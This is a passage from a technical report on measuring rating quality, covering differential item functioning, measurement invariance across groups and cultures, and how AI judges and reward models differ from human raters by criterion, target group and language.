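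Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that one dimension was approximately enough for their four criteria, but they caution that four criteria are too few for a firm conclusion. A halo effect could also make the data look more one-dimensional than the summaries are, because it strengthens the correlations between criteria.

In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) examined how actual ratings differ from the model's predictions. They used 1,600 news summaries that eight people had rated for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. They had 17 AI judges rate the same summaries and fitted separate models to the human and AI ratings. For each summary and criterion, they then calculated the average size of the difference between the actual and predicted ratings. They call this average residual hardness, because a large difference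 may mean that a case is difficult to judge.

The human and AI estimates of quality had a correlation of 0.37, but the correlation for residual hardness was only 0.15. Counting a case as hard if its deviation was above the median for its group of judges, the two groups had trouble with different criteria:

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 50.8% | 74.7% |
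| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

The judges were small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, but their size doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. When Cong and colleagues compared the seven largest judges with only the three expert raters, the rank correlation for quality rose to 0.69, but for residual hardness it was only 0.09. However, averages over so few raters are noisy, which lowers the correlation even if people and AI judges find the same cases difficult.

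A rating can deviate greatly from the model's prediction even when the case was easy to judge. If a fluent summary contains an obvious falsehood, every rater might correctly give it 5 for fluency and 1 for consistency. A model with a single quality value per summary would predict ratings somewhere in between, so both ratings would deviate from its predictions. Models with a separate quality value for each criterion avoid this problem, but they need more data, and a developer who wants a single reward score still has to decide how to weight fluency against consistency.

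## Testing whether a question works the same way in different groups

The many-facet model assumes that each question has the same difficulty for all raters. This assumption fails if a group of raters treats one question differently. Suppose younger and older people rate online comments on several questions. They mostly agree about how hateful the comments are, but the younger raters are more likely to call a comment insulting. The question about insults then shows differential item functioning (DIF), which means that two groups answer it differently at the same level of the property it is meant to measure.

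A difference in average answers isn't enough to show DIF. If the younger raters generally see more hate in the comments, they will give higher ratings on every question, even if each question works the same way in both groups. Specialists call this kind of real group difference "impact". *Differential Item Functioning* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) reviews methods for separating it from DIF.

These methods compare people from different groups who are at the same level. In an exam, the level is a student's ability. For ratings, it can be how hateful a rater finds a comment overall, estimated from the rater's answers to the other questions about that comment.

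### Constant and varying shifts

A common model for a yes-or-no question is

log-odds of "yes" = a × level + d + δ + γ × level

Here a and d describe the question for everyone, while δ and γ are zero for group A and capture how group B differs. If only δ is non-zero, the DIF is uniform, and the gap in log-odds is the same at every level. If γ is non-zero, the DIF is non-uniform, and the gap changes with the level. The table uses a δ of 0.81 for both kinds and a γ of 0.81 for the non-uniform kind:

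| Overall level | Group A says "yes" | Group B, uniform DIF | Group B, non-uniform DIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20% | 36% | 20% |
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 64% | 80% | 90% |

With uniform DIF, group B's odds of saying "yes" are always 2.25 times group A's. With non-uniform DIF, the groups agree about the mildest comments, but the odds ratio rises to about 5 for the most hateful ones. Subtracting 0.81 from group B's log-odds would correct the uniform case but not the non-uniform one.

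### Two tests for DIF

The Mantel-Haenszel test looks for a constant shift. Researchers sort raters by their total on the other questions, then count the answers to the tested question at each level. Suppose each group has 100 raters at each of three levels:

| Overall level | B "yes" | B "no" | A "yes" | A "no" | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 36 | 64 | 20 | 80 | 2.25 |
| Middle | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 2.25 |
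| High | 80 | 20 | 64 | 36 | 2.25 |

At the middle level, 60% of group B and 40% of group A say "yes". Their odds are 60/40 and 40/60, or 1.5 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 2.25. The test combines all the levels into one estimate, where "total" is the number of raters at a level:

odds ratio = sum of (B yes × A no / total) ÷ sum of (B no × A yes / total)

This gives 46.8 / 20.8 = 2.25. Without DIF, the ratio would be close to 1.

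Exam boards usually multiply the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by −2.35. The result here has a size of 1.9, and its sign depends on which group comes first. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) treat a size below 1 as negligible and a size of at least 1.5 as large if it is also significantly greater than 1. Our example meets both conditions for a large difference with 300 raters per group. With only the 100 per group in the middle row, the same odds ratio would count as intermediate because the estimate would be less certain. Maeda and Lu say the test needs hundreds or even thousands of people per group for each question.

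For ratings with three or more categories, researchers compare the two groups' mean ratings at each level, average the differences and divide by the standard deviation. A statistically significant result of 0.25 or more counts as large.

Logistic regression can also detect a varying shift. Researchers fit three models to the same answers:

1. log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × level
2. log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × group
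3. log-odds = b₀ + b₁ × level + b₂ × group + b₃ × group × level

If the second model fits significantly better than the first, the question has uniform DIF. If the third fits better than the second, the DIF is non-uniform. The interaction matters because the Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio would be about 2.2 for the non-uniform column in the earlier table, almost the same as for the uniform column.

Neither test can show that a question is unfair. Maeda and Lu trained language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 school exam questions. Many of the words linked to DIF came from subtopics the exams were supposed to cover. Similarly, doctors might answer a question about medical accuracy differently from other raters because doctors notice more errors.

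### What each level of measurement invariance allows

Psychologists often test a whole questionnaire at once instead of one question at a time. They model each answer as

answer = intercept + loading × latent level + noise

The intercept and loading are the offset and scale factor from the first section, except that each question has its own pair, which may differ between groups. Researchers fit a series of models, constraining more of these numbers to be equal across groups each time, and check whether each added constraint makes the fit significantly worse.

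| Level of invariance | What must be the same in every group | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which property | Only the general structure of the answers |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences within groups, and how strongly the property is related to other things |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Groups' average levels |

*Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* rules out comparing groups' scores if configural invariance fails, because the questionnaire may be measuring different things in each group. This could happen if the groups understood "helpful" differently. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, metric invariance means that a one-unit increase means the same thing in each group. If metric invariance holds, a developer could compare how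 strongly perceived helpfulness predicts repeat use in different countries, but not which country finds the responses more helpful.

Full scalar invariance is often too much to expect. *Measuring Motivations of Crowdworkers* (2017) surveyed people who do small paid tasks online. The loadings were equal across countries and income groups, but some intercepts were not. The researchers used partial scalar invariance, which meant letting five intercepts differ between countries and one between income groups, and comparing averages using the others. They required at least two equal intercepts for each type of motivation.

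A failed test at a stricter level doesn't always prevent comparisons. In *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers*, Sang and Stanton (2021) had 170 people rate a hateful post and a neutral one on questions about violence, fear, unfair accusations and other themes. Loadings and intercepts did not differ significantly by age, but the amount of noise did. Sang and Stanton concluded that older and younger raters hold different beliefs about some kinds of content, but unequal noise doesn't support that conclusion, since it can arise when one group answers less consistently. The lack of a significant difference in loadings and intercepts isn't strong evidence of comparability, because only 27 of the raters were in the older group.

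### Matching groups needs questions already known to be fair

If the other questions also have DIF, raters with the same total score may not be at the same level. Researchers therefore need some questions without DIF before they can test another question for it.

The problem is mathematical, so collecting more ratings doesn't solve it. Take a question with uniform DIF. Add c to the level of everyone in group B and subtract a × c from the question's δ:

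a × (level + c) + d + (δ − a × c) = a × level + d + δ

The predicted answers are the same, so the ratings can't show which description is right. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five questions, two of which have DIF:

| Assumption | δ for questions 1, 2 and 3 | δ for question 4 | δ for question 5 | Change in group B's average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions 1, 2 and 3 are fair | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
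| Question 5 is fair | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

The first row shows the true values in the example. Choosing question 5 as the anchor makes the three fair questions look biased and creates a false difference between the groups. Only the differences between the questions' shifts stay the same. Question 5's shift is 0.2 greater than question 4's in both rows, but that doesn't show which of them is unfair.

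Now suppose all five questions have a δ of 0.8. Raising group B's average level by 0.8 reduces every δ to zero, so no test on the ratings alone can distinguish the DIF from a real group difference. Pairwise training has a similar problem because it leaves one constant undetermined for each prompt.

If both groups rate the same comments, a difference in their ratings can't come from one group getting more hateful comments. But group B could still say "yes" more often either because it finds the comments more hateful or because it says "yes" more readily to everything.

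### Remedies and their assumptions

Each of the usual remedies adds an assumption that the ratings can't confirm:

| Remedy | What researchers do | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen anchors | Match groups on questions they believe are fair | Those questions are fair |
| Purification | Remove questions that fail the test and repeat it | The remaining questions are fair |
| Partial invariance | Let some loadings or intercepts differ and keep the rest equal | The ones they keep equal really are equal |
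| Approximate invariance | Allow a small difference on every question | Differences are small and center on zero |
| Alignment | Look for group averages and spreads that leave a simple pattern of differences | The true pattern is simple |
| Sparsity | Choose the shift that makes the sum of absolute DIF effects smallest | Most questions are fair, or unfair effects roughly balance |

If all questions have the same loading, the sparsity method sets the median DIF effect to zero. In Wallin and Huang's example the true effects are 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8, so the median is zero and the method estimates them correctly. If the effects were 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 instead, it would subtract 0.6 from all of them. The two fair questions would appear to have DIF of −0.6, and two of the three unfair ones would appear to have none.

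Purification can also go wrong, because each round depends on the questions kept in the previous one. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) warns that the final anchors may depend on the starting set and still include unfair questions. Testing other questions against anchors chosen from the same data can produce more false alarms than the stated error rate allows.

Black Americans score higher than white Americans on a standard four-question measure of authoritarianism, which asks about qualities people value in children, such as obedience and independence. Zheng (2026), in *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales*, found that the groups used some response options differently. Adjusting for this reduced the gap but didn't eliminate it. The adjustment depends on anchors, which are assumed to work the same way in both groups, but these come from the same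 short questionnaire. If valuing obedience and respect for elders reflects family norms more than authoritarianism in one group, answers to several questions could shift together, and part of the remaining gap could be an artifact.

Researchers can make their assumptions easier to judge by repeating the analysis with different anchors and reporting whether the result changes. They can also use evidence from outside the ratings being tested. Mishra and colleagues compared demographic groups' safety ratings of images with ratings by five experts who followed written guidelines. On average, about four of the five experts agreed on the rating for an image and its prompt. Such a comparison can show which group's ratings are closer to the guidelines, but not whether the guidelines define harm correctly. Anchoring vignettes are another possible standard.

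### AI judges on a human scale

Sachdeva and Boudol used the Measuring Hate Speech corpus to test whether AI judges use a questionnaire the way people do. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, answered the corpus's ten questions about its comments. The researchers fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at values estimated from human ratings, then used the Rasch equation to estimate each model's severity.

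All nine models were less severe than the median human rater, meaning they found signs of hate more readily. GPT-5.4 was the closest to the median, with a severity of −0.18, and Llama 3.3 70B was the furthest, at −1.27. If a person with a severity of 0 had a 50% chance of choosing the more hateful of two neighboring answers, GPT-5.4 would choose it about 54% of the time and Llama about 78%. Across 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general measure of capability. More capable models tended to flag less, though this could reflect newer training methods rather than better judgment.

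The models also differed from people on particular questions. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each of the 90 combinations of model and question, and 30 were significant. Chance alone would produce about nine significant adjustments at p < 0.1, the most lenient threshold they mark. All nine models were more likely to say that a comment was hate speech than their overall severity predicted. They were generally less likely than predicted to say that it dehumanized people, called for violence or called for genocide.

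For example, one comment used profanity to tell an immigrant to learn the language. About 65% of people rated it dehumanizing, compared with two of the nine models. Another comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both people and models rated it violent, but 75% of people and only one model rated it as calling for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the models interpret the extreme questions more literally than people do, while applying "hate speech" to almost any negative language about an identity group.

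The models agreed closely, but their agreement did not reveal a further problem with the thresholds between neighboring answers. The threshold for moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" should be higher than the one for moving up to "agree". If it is lower, "agree" is not the most likely answer at any level of hatefulness. The thresholds were in the right order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacks, but in no consistent order for those on dehumanization, violence and genocide.

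Even so, the models' agreement on violence was 0.758 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges can agree well if they all skip the same middle options, but then five options give little more information than two. On genocide, another faulty question, the models' agreement was only 0.547, compared with 0.640 among people. The five human answer options on that question had already been merged into two in the corpus.

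When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the AI ratings alone, it ranked the comments much as the human scale did, with a correlation of 0.92. However, the questions on dehumanization, violence and genocide were much further apart on the AI scale, a difference that a developer would miss by checking only the ranking.

The models' severity also depended on which group a comment targeted. Across nine models and 14 groups, a model's severity toward comments about a group differed significantly from its overall severity in 82 of 126 cases. All nine models had a lower threshold for hate in comments about Muslims, and most had a lower one for comments about Jews. They generally had a higher threshold for comments about gay people. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to have a higher threshold and the less capable ones a lower one.

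These results measure how far a model's ratings differ from human ratings, so they don't show whether the model or the raters are right. If the human raters underestimated hostility to Muslims, a model that judged it correctly would look oversensitive. Treating the human scores as fixed is an assumption about anchors, like those in the table of remedies.

Finally, the researchers reversed the order of most of the questions, so that the one on genocide came first. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four least capable. Their odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. A factor of 1.84 would turn a 50% chance into 35%. The new instructions also left out an example from the question about dehumanization, so the order wasn't the only change. Asking each question separately had a large effect on one model, MiniMax M2.5, whose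 severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03.

All these results come from one mostly English collection of comments, and each model rated each comment only once per condition.

### When comments target the rater's own group

Human raters' severity can also depend on whom a comment is about. Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, studied 4,276 Black and white raters from the same corpus. They estimated each rater's severity separately for comments about Black people and comments about white people.

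When a comment was about Black people, the typical Black rater's odds of choosing a more hateful answer were 1.42 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 59%. The typical white rater's odds were 0.97 times as high, a very slight decrease.

Comparing two severities for the same person removes the effect of general habits, such as always choosing extreme answers, because they apply to both kinds of comment. The result is therefore better evidence of a difference in judgment than a gap between two groups' average ratings would be. It still doesn't show whether Black raters notice hostility that others miss or white raters judge the same comments correctly. For this reason, Sachdeva and colleagues call the pattern "annotator identity sensitivity" rather than "bias".

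The pattern describes groups better than individuals. Many people of both races leaned the opposite way from their group, and most individuals' leanings weren't statistically significant. In a separate analysis of eight racial groups, white, Black, Asian and Middle Eastern raters were significantly more sensitive to comments about their own group, but Latino raters weren't, despite a large number of ratings. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) also found only a mild tendency to rate hate against one's own group more highly.

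Groups may also respond to different features of a comment. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyzed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of color from the same corpus. White raters gave slightly higher scores on average, but raters of color responded more strongly to language whose meaning depends on context, such as Spanish-language arguments within a community. A single severity adjustment for each group can't capture this, because the groups may disagree about which of two comments is more hateful.

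### What a DIF test on preference data would need

To test for DIF in preference data, a developer would need to know something about the raters. Sachdeva and colleagues report that datasets of social media content often leave out raters' demographic details. Developers can also look for hidden groups by using a statistical model to sort raters by their answers. This may find people who interpret a question differently but share no demographic trait. But Wallin and Huang caution that finding several groups doesn't prove DIF, since the groups may differ only in their real level of what the question measures.

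The data would also need several questions for each criterion. If raters only say which of two responses is more helpful, there are no other answers on which to match raters from different groups. Developers could ask which response answers the question more fully, which contains more useful detail and which is easier to act on, then test each question against the others. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for single questions, but it relies on assumptions in place of the other questions.

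Matching raters on their total score works only if the questions measure the same property. Raters who give the same total on questions about insults and misinformation might still reasonably differ about political bias, so matching them on that total could make a question about political bias appear to show DIF when it doesn't.

Finally, raters from different groups need to judge many of the same responses. This is impossible with HelpSteer, which has only one rater per response. DICES-350, one of the datasets analyzed in *GRASP* (2023), comes closer. Its raters, split roughly equally among 12 combinations of age and race, rated every conversation on several kinds of safety problem. *GRASP* merges their answers into one overall safety verdict, but a DIF test would keep them separate.

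A large number of ratings can come from too few raters. If ten people each judge 200 responses, the developer has 2,000 ratings but evidence about only ten people. Treating the ratings as independent could make one person's habits look like a difference between groups.

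## How rating habits and values differ between cultures

People in different countries often give the same statement different average ratings. Survey researchers have debated for more than twenty years how much of the difference comes from people's opinions and how much from the way they fill in questionnaires. The question now matters for AI because researchers use national surveys to judge whose values a language model's answers reflect, and developers collect ratings of chatbot responses in several countries.

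### Agreeing, extreme and middle answers

A response style is a tendency to answer in a certain way whatever the question is about. Someone prone to acquiescence, the tendency to agree, might agree both that a response was clear and that it was confusing. Other people favor the ends of the scale or its middle.

*What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarizes a survey of 26 countries by the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing. Japanese respondents agreed least, disagreed most and chose the middle of the scale most. Respondents in mainland China and Hong Kong also chose the middle often and the ends rarely, while those in India and Malaysia did nearly the reverse. People in Northern and Western Europe agreed less often than people in Southern Europe and most of Latin America.

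Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016), in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*, measured the size of such differences among 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. These people answered two kinds of question. One asked how far they agreed with a statement, on a six-point scale. The other described a person, such as someone who likes to do things in an original way, and asked how similar that person was to them. The table gives the share of variation in each style that lay between groups:

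| Style | Agree-disagree statements | Descriptions of people |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | 25% | 25% |
| Extreme | 26% | 28% |

The other three-quarters of the variation was between individuals in the same group. Suppose two groups' averages differ by one standard deviation of the group averages, and individuals follow a bell curve around their group's average. A randomly chosen person from the more extreme group will then be less extreme than a randomly chosen person from the other group about a third of the time. A national average is therefore a poor basis for correcting one person's ratings.

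These shares may include some real differences of opinion, since Smith and colleagues didn't control for what the questions were about. They also recruited people through social networks and community groups, so some of the variation between groups may come from who took part.

A group's response style also depends on the question format. In the same data, groups that agreed more with statements didn't consistently rate the described people as more like themselves, although extreme answering did carry over between the formats. *The impact of response styles on the stability of cross-national comparisons* (Reynolds, Diamantopoulos and Simintiras, 2006) also found that national differences in style changed with the question format. National levels of agreement are steadier within one format. Smith and colleagues cite correlations of 0.5 to 0.7 between surveys that used different questions and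 different people. A correction estimated from agree-disagree questions could still be wrong for ratings of chatbot responses.

Developers also cannot infer a country's response style from its general culture. Harzing found that survey respondents agreed with statements more often in countries where people accept large differences in power, whereas Johnson, Kulesa and colleagues (2005), in *The Relation Between Culture and Response Styles*, found that they agreed less often. Both studies found more frequent agreement in collectivist countries, where people put the group's goals ahead of their own.

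Response styles can change a study's conclusions. *The effect of response style on self-reported Conscientiousness across 20 countries* found that correcting for extreme and neutral answers changed how the samples ranked on conscientiousness. Harzing found that moving from a five-point to a seven-point scale reduced extreme and middle answers but did not eliminate the differences between countries, and had little effect on the tendency to agree. Asking people to rank options removed all these styles, because each position can be used only once, but it also removed any information about whether the options are good.

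### Rating against the people nearby

A man who is 175 cm tall may call himself tall in a country where men average 173 cm, while a man of 180 cm may call himself short where they average 183 cm. The shorter man gives himself the higher height rating, although neither has an unusual response style. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002) call this the reference-group effect in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*

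Only 42 of 76 published questionnaire comparisons showed East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, which is no better than chance. Yet many scholars expect this difference. When Heine and colleagues showed one such questionnaire to 14 academics who specialized in Japan, most expected the difference on every one of the 23 statements.

The researchers tested whether reference groups could explain the mismatch by recruiting 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Each person filled in the questionnaire three times. The standard version gave only weak support for the expected difference. The difference was large when people compared themselves with members of the other culture, but it reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots. In that version, the Canadians described themselves as more tied to other people than the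 Japanese did.

Those answers could reflect stereotypes about the other country. Heine and colleagues therefore looked at about 1,700 earlier participants who had not been asked to make a comparison. Within Canada, people of Asian descent were more collectivist than people of European descent. Within Japan, people who had never lived in the West were more collectivist than those who had. But the expected pattern disappeared between the two countries, and Canadians scored higher than Japanese participants on both individualist and collectivist statements.

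Higher scores on both kinds of statement could come from a greater tendency to agree. But subtracting one score from the other cancels any constant tendency to agree, and the difference still didn't distinguish the countries, so this objection doesn't rule out the reference-group explanation. The effects within countries were small, however, explaining about 4% of the variation in the difference between the two scores in both Canada and Japan.

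A simple formula shows what the effect can do to national averages:

rating = own level − w × local average

Here w is the weight people give to comparison with those around them. If two countries have average levels of 2 and 6, their average ratings are 2 and 6 when w is 0, 1 and 3 when w is 0.5, and both 0 when w is 1. Comparison with compatriots can therefore shrink or hide a gap between averages. It can also reverse the order of two individuals, as with the two men's heights, but reversing the averages requires another factor, such as a difference in response style that works in the opposite direction.

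*What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?* (Kusano and Jami, 2025) disputes that the effect is a serious problem. In three international datasets, people in richer countries rated their own socioeconomic status higher. This relationship would not have appeared if everyone had compared themselves only with compatriots. Kusano and Jami conclude that most people read the scale in absolute terms.

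Their result rules out a w of 1 for social status, but not a w of 0.5, which would halve every gap between countries without changing the correlation with wealth. Status may also be unusually easy to compare across countries, because people learn from news and travel which countries are rich. A rater may have little idea how harmful people elsewhere find a joke.

People rating AI responses might use other chatbots as their reference group. If chatbots usually write clumsily in someone's language, that person could give a decent response a 5. Changing the answer options may not help, since *How are personality judgments made* found that judgments were equally relative with seven-point ratings and yes-or-no choices. Pairwise choices would help, as they do when some raters are more severe than others.

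### Whether value surveys measure the same thing everywhere

The World Values Survey has asked people about religion, family, politics and other subjects since 1981. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested its main value scales for measurement invariance. They concluded that most were not comparable outside a small number of rich Western countries.

Their evidence was narrower than this conclusion suggests. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) points out that they compared only four of the ten cultural zones that researchers use with the survey, three of them represented by one country each. He repeated the test in all ten zones with an index of twelve questions about personal autonomy, sexual and reproductive choice, gender equality and people's say in decisions. In every zone, at least one question had a weak or reversed link to the value it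 was meant to measure. The index therefore failed even configural invariance, the weakest of the levels described earlier.

The index's three questions on whether divorce, abortion and homosexuality are acceptable did much better, with approximately equal loadings and intercepts in all the survey's countries. Researchers can therefore compare average acceptance of these things across countries, even if they can't compare the whole index.

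Welzel and Inglehart, who developed the survey's value scales, answered the critics in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2016). They compare their index to a cost-of-living index, which includes both rent and bread even if the two prices don't rise together. On this view, answers to its questions needn't correlate within a country, and the index should be judged by whether national averages predict other things, such as democracy. Sokolov replies that the index mixes several values, which hides how each one relates to democracy.

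*Non-invariance?* (Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues, 2023) also argues that a question's correlations with other questions can change even if everyone understands it in the same way, because a scale's ends limit how much answers can vary. If half of a country answers "yes" to a question, the variance is 0.25, but if 95% do, it is below 0.05.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, called several of these arguments conceptually and statistically incorrect. Fischer, Karl and colleagues, in *Evidence of validity does not rule out systematic bias*, accepted that narrow use of the tests can mislead, but disagreed that expected correlations should take priority. If people in democracies happened to use higher numbers, the index would predict democracy better even though nobody's values had changed. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023)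 maintained their position in *Against the Mainstream*, and the dispute continues.

Even if Welzel and his colleagues are right, the defense is of limited use in AI alignment. An index can predict democracy well even when its averages are too high in some countries and too low in others, but a developer who trains a model to match a country's average answer needs that average to be right.

The Portrait Values Questionnaire, which contains the descriptions of people mentioned above, has a better record. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites two studies that found metric invariance for the questionnaire's short version in the European Social Survey, but metric invariance isn't enough to compare countries' average scores.

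Researchers therefore usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's answers. Someone who rates honesty 6 and wealth 4 and someone who rates them 5 and 3 then both get +1 and −1. This removes a general tendency to give high ratings, but it would also remove a real difference if the first person cared more about both. It doesn't correct for a tendency to choose the ends of the scale.

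These weaknesses carry over when researchers use the surveys to assess AI. Wightman and colleagues put questions from the European Social Survey to ten language models and compared the answers with those of 50,116 people in 30 countries. For each question, their alignment score is

alignment = 1 − (distance between the two answers / number of answer options)

On average, the models agreed most with people in Sweden and least with people in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. Response style could affect this result. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.8 with someone who answers 2 or 4 and 0.6 with someone who answers 1 or 5, so it appears closer to countries where people avoid the ends of the scale. Wightman and colleagues checked for this and found that extreme answering didn't explain their main findings. Response style may still matter for two models that often chose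 the midpoint.

The models' own answers are unstable too. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) asked twelve models ten questions that researchers use to place countries on a cultural map. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, variation from rewording and random sampling exceeded the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. A claim that a model "thinks like" a country can therefore be wrong because of errors in measuring either the model or the country.

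### What feedback from several countries can show

Surveys measure people's general values, but four public datasets contain judgments closer to those used in AI training. PRISM and one part of DICES, a collection of safety judgments on chatbot conversations, appeared earlier in this report. The other two are D3CODE, from Google researchers, which covers offensive language, and Community Alignment, from Meta, which covers preferences between responses.

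| Dataset | Raters | Task | What a gap between countries could reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Score responses in their own conversations from 1 to 100 | Values, scale use, or different prompts and responses |
| DICES-990 | 173 people in the United States and India | Answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to safety questions about 990 conversations | Values, understanding, or the threshold for "yes" |
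| D3CODE | Over 4,000 people in 21 countries | Rate the offensiveness of about 4,500 sentences on a five-point scale | Values, understanding or scale use |
| Community Alignment | About 3,000 people in five countries | Choose the best of four responses | Values or understanding, but not severity |

D3CODE, with roughly 200 people per country, is better suited than PRISM or DICES to measuring what share of the variation lies between countries. PRISM averages only 20 people per country, and because its raters wrote their own prompts, a country's average also depends on what its people asked about. DICES covers only two countries, so it can show whether Indian and American raters differ but not how much countries vary in general.

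In the first three datasets, the ratings alone can't show whether people differ in how they use the scale or in their values. D3CODE gave its raters a questionnaire about moral values and found that these values helped explain differences in what people consider offensive. But the questionnaire also used rating scales, so someone who tends to pick high numbers may both report strong moral values and rate more sentences as very offensive. This would create a correlation even if moral values and views on offensiveness were unrelated. Subtracting each person's average answer on the questionnaire would be one way to check.

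D3CODE's raters all worked in English, which is a further complication. Harzing found that countries looked slightly more alike when people answered in English than in their own language. Requiring English also excludes most people in many countries.

Community Alignment asks raters to choose a response instead of scoring each one. This avoids differences in how severely raters score, but the choices don't show whether raters in any country found the chosen response acceptable.

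### Three explanations for one gap

Suppose people in countries A and B rate the harmfulness of the same three texts from 1 to 5. The table gives country A's average ratings and two possible results for country B:

| Text | Country A | Country B, first case | Country B, second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| An insult to a politician | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| A joke about a religion | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

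Country B's overall average is half a point higher in both cases. In the first case, even the soup recipe gets a higher rating. People in B are unlikely to find the recipe more harmful, so they probably use the numbers differently. In the second case, the whole gap comes from the joke. B rates it a point above the insult and A rates it half a point below, a reversal that a constant difference in severity could not produce.

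The second case still has two explanations. People in B may have stricter standards for jokes about religion, or their word for "harmful" may also mean "disrespectful". More specific questions might show which explanation is right, but more ratings of the same kind wouldn't. Researchers could ask whether the joke might lead someone to attack a believer, and separately whether it would offend one. If A and B agree on both questions, they probably understood "harmful" differently. If B still gives higher ratings, they are more likely to have different standards.

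Researchers could also randomly assign bilingual people in one country to either language version. The two groups should hold the same values on average, so a gap between their scores would come from the language or the translation. Another test is to ask raters whether a website should keep or remove each text. A rater who scores everything half a point higher than everyone else but would remove the same texts shares their standards and only uses the scale differently.

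The reference-group effect is harder to classify as a difference in rating habits or in values. If people in one culture rarely see insults online, an ordinary insult may strike them as extreme. They might be using the rating scale differently, or the insult might hurt them more. Showing everyone the same range of comments first would reveal whether the gap in ratings depends on what people are used to, but a developer would still have to decide whether to correct for it.

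A gap in ratings can also have several causes at once. Smith and colleagues found that people who saw themselves as consistent across situations gave more extreme answers, so correcting for extreme answering could remove part of a real difference in how people see themselves. Comparing ratings within the same person, as in the earlier study of Black and white raters, is safer because it removes only the habits that a rater applies to all the material.

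### Countries contain many cultures

Most research on whose values language models share compares countries. In Wightman and colleagues' data, the country where someone lived explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how closely they agreed with a given model. Fifteen characteristics such as education, income and religion together explained a similar or smaller amount. The average gap between Protestants and Muslims in alignment with the models was 0.05, more than half the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria.

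The differences between countries hardly changed when the researchers reweighted the samples to have similar mixes of age, education, religion and other characteristics, so population makeup alone doesn't explain them. But they don't necessarily reflect deep cultural values. For most of the models, country explained much less when the researchers used only the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers suggest that the broader questions may partly capture a country's current politics and media.

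Response styles also vary within countries. In Harzing's survey, Malaysians of Chinese descent answered differently from Malays, and their style generally fell between that of Malays and that of people in mainland China and Hong Kong. A single correction for all Malaysian raters would therefore not fit both groups.

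## Scores that AI evaluators give the same text in different languages

When people in two countries rate responses differently, the cause may be their response styles, their values or the language. The effect of language is easier to isolate with an AI evaluator, because it can score the same response in many languages. If the translations are accurate, any change in its scores comes from the language.

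### Higher scores for languages with less training data

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, ran this test with eight AI evaluators in 23 languages. Four were reward models and four were AI judges, which rated each response from 1 to 5 after reading instructions in the response's language. The texts came from an English benchmark that pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt, and from *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which translates it into 22 languages. Zhou and colleagues used 100 prompts per language from each of four categories: ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. They scored only the worse responses, because scores for good ones cluster at the top of the scale.

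The four judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi and 3.51 in Greek, but 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave their highest average scores to Greek and their lowest to English. Languages with more available training data, as measured by their share of web pages, tended to get lower scores from the reward models (a rank correlation of −0.81) and, less strongly, from the judges. One exception was Indonesian, which has far less data than English but was among the reward models' three lowest-scoring languages.

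Training a judge for multilingual evaluation doesn't necessarily prevent score differences between languages. M-Prometheus, the only evaluator with such training, gave the chat responses an average of 3.75 in Hindi and 2.59 in Italian. The evaluators mostly agreed on which languages scored highest and lowest, but not on the rest. Some pairs of evaluators had almost uncorrelated language averages, so an offset estimated for one evaluator may not suit another.

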